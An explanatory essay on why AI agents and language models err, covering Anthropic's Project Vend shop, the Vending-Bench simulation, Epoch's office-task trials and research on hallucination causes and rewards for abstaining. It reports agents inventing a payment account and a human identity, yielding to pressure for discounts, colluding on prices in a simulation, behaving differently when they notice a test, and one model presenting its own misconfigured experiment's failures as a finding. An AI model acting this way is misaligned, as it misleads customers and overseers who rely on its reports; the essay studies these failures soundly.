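The car wash question and the economics exam test one answer at a time. In spring 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7's practical sense over about a month by putting it in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a mini-fridge with baskets on top, and an iPad for paying. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, built and stocked it. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the successes and mistakes of the shopkeeper, which the staff nicknamed Claudius.

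### The first month

Claudius was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, chat with customers on Slack, and email wholesalers or Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work for an hourly fee. The emails never left the experiment, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

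Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for Chocomel, a chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money, and several kinds of errors contributed to its troubles.

In the clearest case of confabulation, Claudius for a time told customers to send Venmo payments to an account it had made up. As with the page number in an invented legal citation, nothing in the message showed that the account was not real.

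Most of the other mistakes were failures of practical sense:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius promised to keep the request in mind.
- It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
- One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold many for less than it had paid. Buying these cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
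- It handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them, let others claim the discounts afterwards, and gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although one employee estimated that they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. A discount that large loses money on anything marked up by less than a third. When the employee questioned the policy, Claudius replied "You make an excellent point!" and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

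Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That explains the discounts better than the Irn-Bru, where the helpful reply would also have been the profitable one. Poor memory may also have contributed to the return of the discount codes, since Anthropic lists memory among the main difficulties of the first phase. If Claudius didn't record a decision, or didn't look it up later, that decision could not affect what it did the following week.

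### The blue blazer

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person existed. When a real employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

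Promising the delivery was a failure of practical sense, because a program can't carry a drink across an office. But the promise followed from a confabulation, the invented human life that Claudius had been describing since the night before. The instructions may have contributed by giving Claudius a name, an email address and a "home office". They also described it as "a digital agent", so its claim to be a person contradicted them.

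After employees objected, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then worked out that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its colleagues and stopped claiming to be a person. This is the trial's clearest case of reaching a correct conclusion for a false reason. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

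### A second attempt

In December 2025, Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* that the shop had begun to make money in a second phase. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and Claudius was also running machines in New York and London. It now used Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was specially trained for the job. Anthropic and Andon Labs also rewrote the instructions and added tools, several of which dealt directly with earlier mistakes.

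| Error in the first phase | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented payment account | A tool for creating payment links | Claudius could collect payment before ordering |
| Sales below cost | Purchase costs always visible; prices and delivery times researched before quoting | Higher prices, longer but more realistic waits |
| Discounts and gifts | Better prompts; a second agent acting as chief executive | About 80 per cent fewer discounts, half as many gifts |
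| Claim to be a person | No specific remedy | No repeat reported |

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was another copy of the same model. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell under Seymour Cash, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25 per cent discount on a $4 item costs the shop $1 and a refund costs it the full $4, so the fall in discounts makes the new management look stricter than it was. Anthropic concedes that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

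Cash's management messages also contained at least one plausible-looking error. A message that Anthropic reprints to illustrate its dramatic tone gives a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap should be $12,350.80. On other nights, the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence" until staff stopped this with firmer prompts.

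Some of the remaining mistakes were serious. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would know about that law, but they might have noticed that 65 cents was the middle of the suppliers' price range, so the shop stood to gain nothing on average and was taking on a risk for free. Cash's own rules set a minimum margin of 50 per cent.

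When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the person who had reported the thefts a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. In a vote on what to call the new chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for one name. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to run the company.

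Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the shop. One reporter gave Claudius a forged document stating that the business existed partly for the enjoyment of the newspaper's staff, and fake board minutes that suspended Cash's powers.

### Was it the model or the checklist?

Anthropic introduced the newer models and the new procedures over the same months and kept no shop running with the old ones for comparison, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The customers, who were Anthropic staff, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even with the original Claudius.

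There is still reason to give the procedures much of the credit. Anthropic counts the requirement to check prices and delivery times before answering among its most effective changes. A shopkeeper that can always see what it paid for a cube needs much less judgement to avoid selling it at a loss. Cash added a layer of supervision but not a different point of view, and did little good. Clothius, an agent with its own tools for designing and ordering branded clothing, was more successful. Anthropic thinks the clear division of labour helped.

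The remaining errors also fit this reading. No checklist covered onion contracts, shoplifters or a disputed vote, and in those situations the newer models still accepted whatever the last person had told them. A fairer test would have given Sonnet 3.7 the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 the old ones, and used equally mischievous customers for both.

Later trials are also hard to interpret. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and it has since put models in charge of larger businesses. A café in Stockholm lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before a GPT model took over, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so the loss alone is weak evidence about Gemini's judgement. Distill Intelligence,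 a site that tracks AI companies, reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales for Andon Labs and knowingly lost money on one event for publicity.

### Vending-Bench

A simulation can give different models the same tools and customers. Andon Labs built one, Vending-Bench, before it opened the real shop. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model in the current version runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, and the main score is an average over five runs.

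*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarizes the rules. The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for products online, negotiates with suppliers by email, and moves stock from storage to the vending machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and a model goes bankrupt after ten missed payments.

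The score is the money in the bank at the end of a run. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the model can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time, and the program trims older material. As in the real shop, a model that doesn't write down a supplier's terms may lose them.

Models differ under these fixed conditions, so Claudius's newer models probably helped somewhat in the second phase, but progress has been uneven. ZenML lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the leader at the time of its account, while Distill Intelligence reports that the later Claude Fable 5 did worse than expected. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year.

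In a version published in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the single-machine scores because competitors take some of the sales. The models also began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Fixing prices with competitors is generally illegal, but any profit from it raises a score based on the bank balance.

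The bank balance also doesn't reflect some errors that a real shop would expose. Simulated customers buy more or less as the price and the weather change, but they don't start a craze for tungsten cubes, ask for a discount because a colleague got one, or forge board minutes. Behavior like this caused much of the damage to Claudius. An invented payment account might lose no money in a simulation that credits every sale automatically. ZenML reports that models also sometimes notice they are in a simulation. They may then behave differently than they would with real customers. In response, Andon Labs makes "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business and continue it as a simulation. This allows repeated runs from a realistic starting point, though the customers after that point are still simulated.

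### Stronger models at office work

The models in Project Vend are now old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested much stronger ones on work its own employees do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each got one attempt at each task and no human help.

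Epoch's staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65 per cent. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. However, the average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try.

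One mistake from that round resembled those in the shop. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much they could write, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who had opened a few of the blank replies would have suspected the limit first. Hong and colleagues found the models stronger on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and weaker on those that called for judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart no longer communicated its point.

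Epoch published another round with newer models on 17 November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap is a good reason to test judgement on real work, but this test was done at one small organisation, and the marks depend on what its staff consider good.

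Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a paid contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its draft may not catch the faults that Epoch's staff would.

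## Architecture, training data or incentives: weighing the causes

Anthropic's shop and Epoch's office tasks show what models get wrong but not why, because the models differed in design, size and training. To find a cause, researchers need to change one of these and keep the rest the same. They have proposed five main explanations for plausible errors, each with different predictions.

| Candidate cause | Prediction |
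|---|---|
| Architecture: the design of the network and the form in which it receives text | Models of a different design make different errors, and better training doesn't remove them |
| Data: facts that the training text omits or gets wrong | Errors cluster on rare, unstated or misreported facts |
| Incentives: the rewards in training and the marks in tests | The same model guesses more or less when only the reward changes |
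| Capacity: a network too small to hold what the data contain | Larger models make fewer errors |
| Framing: the wording of the question | The same model gets the same problem right in other words |

The causes can combine. For a model to invent a birthday, the real date must be missing from the training text, and something must make the model answer anyway.

### Must every model make errors?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that no language model can be right about everything, whatever its design, training data or prompts. They treat a model as any program that takes in a text and eventually returns another. They assume a function that gives the one correct output for every input, and they say a model hallucinates if it ever returns anything else.

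The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. List the programs as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate program, and list all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define f so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from what h₀ returns, the correct answer to s₁ differs from what h₁ returns, and so on. Every program then gets at least one prompt wrong. If the correct answer to each prompt also differs from what all the earlier programs on the list return, every program gets infinitely many prompts wrong.

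The theorem applies to every program, including a bigger network, so it gives no reason to blame the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The proof also relies on an f chosen to make every program on the list fail. Real birthdays and court decisions weren't chosen that way, and a large enough table could hold all of them. Xu and colleagues accept that their result doesn't cover errors on problems a model is able to compute. Invented citations and bad advice about car washes are errors of this kind.

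OpenAI's researchers give the usual reply, that a model can decline to answer. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although "I don't know" would count as an error under their formal definition, since f allows only one output per prompt. They add that a useful model must eventually answer something it hasn't seen, and will then be wrong in some possible world, though not necessarily ours.

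Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. For example, a model might answer every prompt of up to a million words correctly and every longer prompt wrongly. If only one prompt in a billion is longer than that, its users will see one error in a billion prompts. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of error as small as desired.

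Their proof is no more practical than the one it answers. They assume nothing about how facts are related, so in the worst case a model can reliably answer a prompt only if its training data included that prompt. No one could collect that much data. Still, they seem right to conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the explanation must lie in the data or the algorithm, and that the diagonal argument doesn't help to find it.

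### Composing two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a more specific limit. A prompt might name the mother of each of n people, give each mother's profession, and then ask for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model must compose two functions, first finding that John's mother is Helen and then that Helen is a doctor.

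A transformer is a stack of layers, each with H attention heads that pass information between tokens. Each head computes a weighted average of lists of d numbers, one list per token, and stores each number with p bits of precision.

The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen, but Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so her message has to describe everyone's profession. With n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If her message is any shorter, two lists will sometimes produce the same message, and Xavier can't know which one is right.

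A single transformer layer is in the same position. A weighted average is one sum divided by another, so the tokens that list the professions make their own separate contribution to it. That contribution is d + 1 numbers for each head, or H(d + 1)p bits in total. If this is less than n log₂ n, and the lists are random, the layer gives a wrong answer with a probability of at least

[n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p] / (3n log₂ n)

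A small layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number contributes 12,480 bits. The limit takes effect at about 1,200 people, and with 2,000 people the layer must be wrong at least 14 per cent of the time.

Real models have dozens of layers, though, so one layer can find Helen and the next can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues say that their result does not hold for more than one layer, although they suspect that the weakness persists.

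Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the proof to deeper networks. They show that a small network with L + 1 layers can easily compute a chain of L functions, while a network with L layers can do so only if its size grows with a power of the prompt's length. A single-layer network can also compute the chain if it writes down the L intermediate results. This is a rare mathematical proof that written reasoning lets a model do something it otherwise couldn't.

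The extended limit is far from anything a user will encounter. It applies when H × d × p is no more than n raised to the power 1/2^(4L), where n is now the length of the prompt. With two layers of the size in the example above, the number of tokens in the prompt would have to be more than a thousand digits long. Models may still fail on shorter prompts, but the theorem doesn't explain why. One example is the family-tree puzzle from the first section, where a model guessed at John's grandchild although the puzzle involved only nine people.

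### Counting letters

How a model receives text is also part of its design, and it has a clearer effect. Developers usually build the vocabulary of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the word "strawberry" may be one token or several, depending on the model. Either way, the network receives a number for each token rather than the letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly, from text that spells words out.

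This seems a good explanation of why language models were notorious for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the number of Rs in 7,790 English words and found a significant failure rate. Small open models did worse. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), they scored close to the 33 per cent expected from random answers, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. That is a reasonable guess for a model that can't count, since most letters in an English word occur only once.

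*CharBench* (2025) found only weak correlations between how a word divides into tokens and whether a model miscounts its letters. The number of times the letter occurs was a much better predictor. Models therefore seem to have trouble with counting itself, as well as with seeing the letters. Writing the steps out helps with both problems, as it seems to have done for DeepSeek-R1.

Asking how many Rs are in "strawberry" is no longer a useful test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots answered correctly by November 2025, but that Gemini failed when the question included an extra R in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper reproduces replies that suggest developers had trained recent models on the question. Its evidence is a few hand-picked screenshots, which don't show how often the models failed.

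### Models of other designs

Other kinds of language model also hallucinate, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't explain it. Even the very simple bigram models that Miao and Kearns trained produced false statements. Kalai and Vempala say the statistical cause they identify has "nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture or data quality". The limit on composing facts isn't unique to transformers either, since *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model.

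State-space models are a kind of recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with recurrent models and hybrids of the two on 20 tasks. Neither group hallucinated more overall, but they differed greatly on two tasks. In one, models answered questions about little-known facts. In the other, they had to complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, which a model can get wrong by reciting the familiar version. The table shows scores out of 100, with the recurrent or hybrid model first in each pair.

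| Models compared | Rare facts | Altered proverbs |
|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba and Falcon | 0.7 and 17.5 | 58.8 and 38.9 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 7.6 and 13.6 | 53.7 and 42.7 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B and Gemma 2 9B | 16.0 and 18.2 | 43.4 and 34.4 |

The transformers recalled more rare facts but were also more likely to recite memorized text when the prompt required something else. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models rely less on stored text and more on the prompt. That is plausible, but the paired models also differ in their training. FalconMamba's score of 0.7 is so low that wrongly formatted answers may partly explain it, since the task requires an exact match.

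Smaller design changes can also matter. *Differential Transformer* (2024) changed the attention mechanism of a 3-billion-parameter model, and the new version made fewer errors when the correct facts were already in the prompt.

Another possible cause is writing from left to right, since a model that has begun a sentence about someone's birthday has to name a date. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream avoid this by filling in masked tokens in any order, although the network inside them is still a transformer. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), LLaDA gave false answers to 381 of 600 prompts and Dream to 372, and 347 of those prompts were the same. The models were both right or both wrong on 90 per cent of the prompts, compared with about 53 per cent if their errors had been unrelated. Questions that are hard for one of these models are evidently hard for the other too, and writing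 in a different order hasn't solved the problem.

### False text, missing text and new facts

Language models can invent birthdays even when their training data is true, but other errors come from false sources. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly causes sore eyes and dark eyelids after exposure to blue light from screens. They described it in a blog post and two preprints by fictitious authors, and planted clues that it was fake, such as an acknowledgement thanking a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

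Chatbots presented bixonimania, a hoax condition, as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to blue light. People made the same mistake when a paper in the medical journal Cureus cited one of the hoax preprints. The journal later retracted the paper. After Nature reported the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers.

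A model that repeats the claim about blue light is repeating misinformation rather than confabulating, so the remedy is different. Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can help when it is unsure of a birthday, but not when it has learned a falsehood as confidently as it learns facts. Correcting the sources did help in this case. Chatbots that search the web may also have found the preprints that way, in which case the fault lay mostly in how they evaluated a source, not in their training data.

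Training text can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out that people write about what is notable and skip what everyone knows. In one very large collection of text, "murdered" occurred several times as often as "blinked". A program that used these word counts to estimate how often events happen would rank murder as more common than blinking.

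Reporting bias may contribute to the car wash mistake, since hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash. But it can't be the full explanation, because models could usually supply the missing fact once a prompt pointed them towards it, both in Jo's follow-up question and in the retried impossible tasks.

This objection does not rule out a weaker version of the explanation. Text about short distances often recommends walking but seldom considers whether the errand requires a car. A model could therefore learn a strong link between "50 metres" and "walk", but only a weak one between the question and a fact it has learned well. The distance experiments fit this account, because the models' preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way whether or not the errand required the car. But other causes would produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the explanation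 by adding text that states such obvious conditions to the training data of one copy of a model, then comparing that copy with an unaltered one on paired questions like the couch and the lamp.

True statements can also cause errors when they are used in fine-tuning, a later stage of training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions with correct answers. They first tested which answers the model already knew, then varied the proportion of new facts in the training set. The model learned new facts more slowly than it learned to state familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, it made more mistakes on questions about facts it had already known.

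Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to produce statements that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Stopping the training early prevented most of the drop in accuracy, as did replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The effects of data and incentives are hard to separate here because each new fact, though true, was also an example of answering a question to which the model didn't know the answer.

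### Does size help?

Larger models usually know more. In the medical exam study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, each developer's smaller model scored lower than its larger one, by 8.7 percentage points on average. But the models differed in more than size. Meta's smaller model, for example, came out nine months before its larger one and belonged to an earlier generation.

Model size has a less consistent effect on hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) estimated rates in 30 languages and found that the smaller Llama and Qwen models hallucinated significantly more than the larger ones. The reverse was true for Gemma, although both rates were low, and the two EuroLLM models didn't differ significantly. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often models answered when they should have abstained, and found that the rate differed by size in four of the five families tested.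 It fell from 38.0 to 12.7 per cent between Qwen's 4B and 9B models, but rose from 25.2 to 38.0 per cent between Ministral's 3B and 14B models.

A small network can't store as many facts as a large one, so capacity must limit accuracy at some point. But a small model can decline to answer instead of guessing. One with only 1.7 billion parameters does so on most questions it can't answer correctly, and it has one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

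### The same model in different words

The framing of a prompt clearly affects how often a model hallucinates. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) reports that when LLaMA-2-7B answered questions from supplied documents, it hallucinated between 32 and 40 per cent of its sentences with one prompt template and about 16 per cent with another. LLaMA-2-7B is old and small, but Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in two newer models when the prompt allowed them to answer "I don't know".

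Rewording a prompt doesn't change the network, its training data or its past rewards. If rewording fixes an error, the model was already able to avoid it, so neither limited capacity nor a missing fact can fully explain the error. The wording can't fully explain it either, since most people would get the arithmetic problem about the kiwis right whether or not it mentioned that some were small. Something in the model's design or training must explain why the wording matters so much.

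### Changing only the reward

The cleanest experiments on incentives train the same model twice with different rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with two small open models. Both rewards gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the ternary reward gave 0.

The training method samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The binary reward gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the group also contains a correct answer, training discourages the wrong answer and "I don't know" equally, and abstention soon disappears. The ternary reward scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a correct one.

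The table shows the models' average results, in per cent, on four sets of factual questions, which they answered without access to documents. "Fine-tuned" models learned by imitating the correct answers. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from 100 per cent.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
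| | Fine-tuned | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Fine-tuned | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| | Binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Ternary reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Changing the reward for "I don't know" cut Llama's wrong answers by two-thirds. It also lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.7 points, or about one correct answer lost for every seven or eight wrong ones avoided. Qwen's accuracy fell by 10 points. When the models could consult retrieved documents, the change reduced Llama's wrong answers from 47.7 to 18.8 per cent and its accuracy from 52.2 to 44.4 per cent.

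Most of the abstentions were justified. Llama declined 48.5 per cent of the questions under the ternary reward, and the loss of 5.7 points of accuracy suggests that it would have got only about 12 per cent of those right. Fine-tuning the two models to imitate correct answers made both less accurate than they had been with no extra training, much as one would expect from the work of Gekhman and colleagues.

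Other experiments have found effects in the same direction. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement training can reduce a model's refusals by more than 80 per cent, so that it confidently answers mathematical problems that have no solution. Making one training problem in ten unanswerable largely restored the refusals with little loss of accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

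*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information and found that a small proportion of refusals in the training data also helped. When refusals made up 10 per cent of the data, wrong answers fell from 47.0 to about 37 per cent, while correct answers fell only from 53.0 to 52.5 per cent. Raising the proportion to 30 per cent lowered accuracy to 50.5 per cent and didn't make the model decline more often.

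### When abstaining pays too well

Rewarding caution too much can stop a model from learning. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed ternary reward sometimes makes a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. If every reply in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. Wei and colleagues used the same three reward values without this problem, so the outcome must also depend on the model, the questions or the details of training.

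In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) estimate when rewarding "I don't know" could train a model to stop answering. Suppose a correct answer earns r, a wrong one earns nothing, and "I don't know" earns b. A model that is right with probability p earns pr on average from answering, so answering should survive training if pr is greater than b. They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that got 70.1 per cent of the school mathematics problems it attempted right. With r set to 1, the rule implies that answering is at risk once b reaches about 0.70.

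No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, in this experiment or the researchers' other ones. When pr/b was well below 1, the mathematics model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems. An ideal learner would have kept answering the problems it was sure of, but the model seems to have learned a general habit of declining as well as when to decline.

Bottman and Oblomkov also taught models to bluff. In one task, the model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The model received a reward for answering "yes" even without a valid proof. To be rewarded for answering "no", it also had to list correctly everything that did follow. When the reward for the unchecked "yes" was too high, the model gave that answer almost every time. Yet a simple classifier the researchers had fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the model's internal state. Here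 the reward alone produced confident falsehoods in a model that still had the information to avoid them.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* points out that training with a fixed reward also gives a model only one level of caution. A developer who wants several levels would have to train several models, or train one to follow a stated confidence target.

### Similar designs, different rates

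Transformers of similar size can guess at very different rates, which suggests that the transformer's design does not determine how often a model guesses. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Phi-4 14B wrongly committed to an answer 19.5 per cent of the time and Ministral 14B 38.0 per cent. The gap between commercial models is wider. The website Live in the Future lists spring 2026 hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

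On its own, this comparison is suggestive at best, because companies don't publish the full designs of their leading models, which also differ in data, size and training. Wei and colleagues' experiment avoids most of these problems. It compared two versions of Llama that had the same design, size and pretraining but were trained with different rewards, and one gave three times as many wrong answers as the other. Architecture alone therefore can't determine how often a model guesses.

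The argument applies only to guessing, not to gaps in a model's knowledge. The ternary reward turned wrong answers into abstentions, but Llama got about as many questions right as before any training. How much a model knows must depend on its data, its capacity and perhaps its design, as the recurrent models' poor scores on rare facts suggest. The experiments also show that rewards can cause guessing, but not that they did so in a particular commercial chatbot. Settling that would require the developers to disclose the rewards they used.

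It is also unclear how far any of this applies to failures of practical sense. Rewarding abstention worked on questions where a model had some sign that it might be wrong. In the distance experiments, some models favoured walking to the car wash by odds of thousands to one or more. A model that confident would not answer "I don't know", so it would not collect the reward for abstaining.
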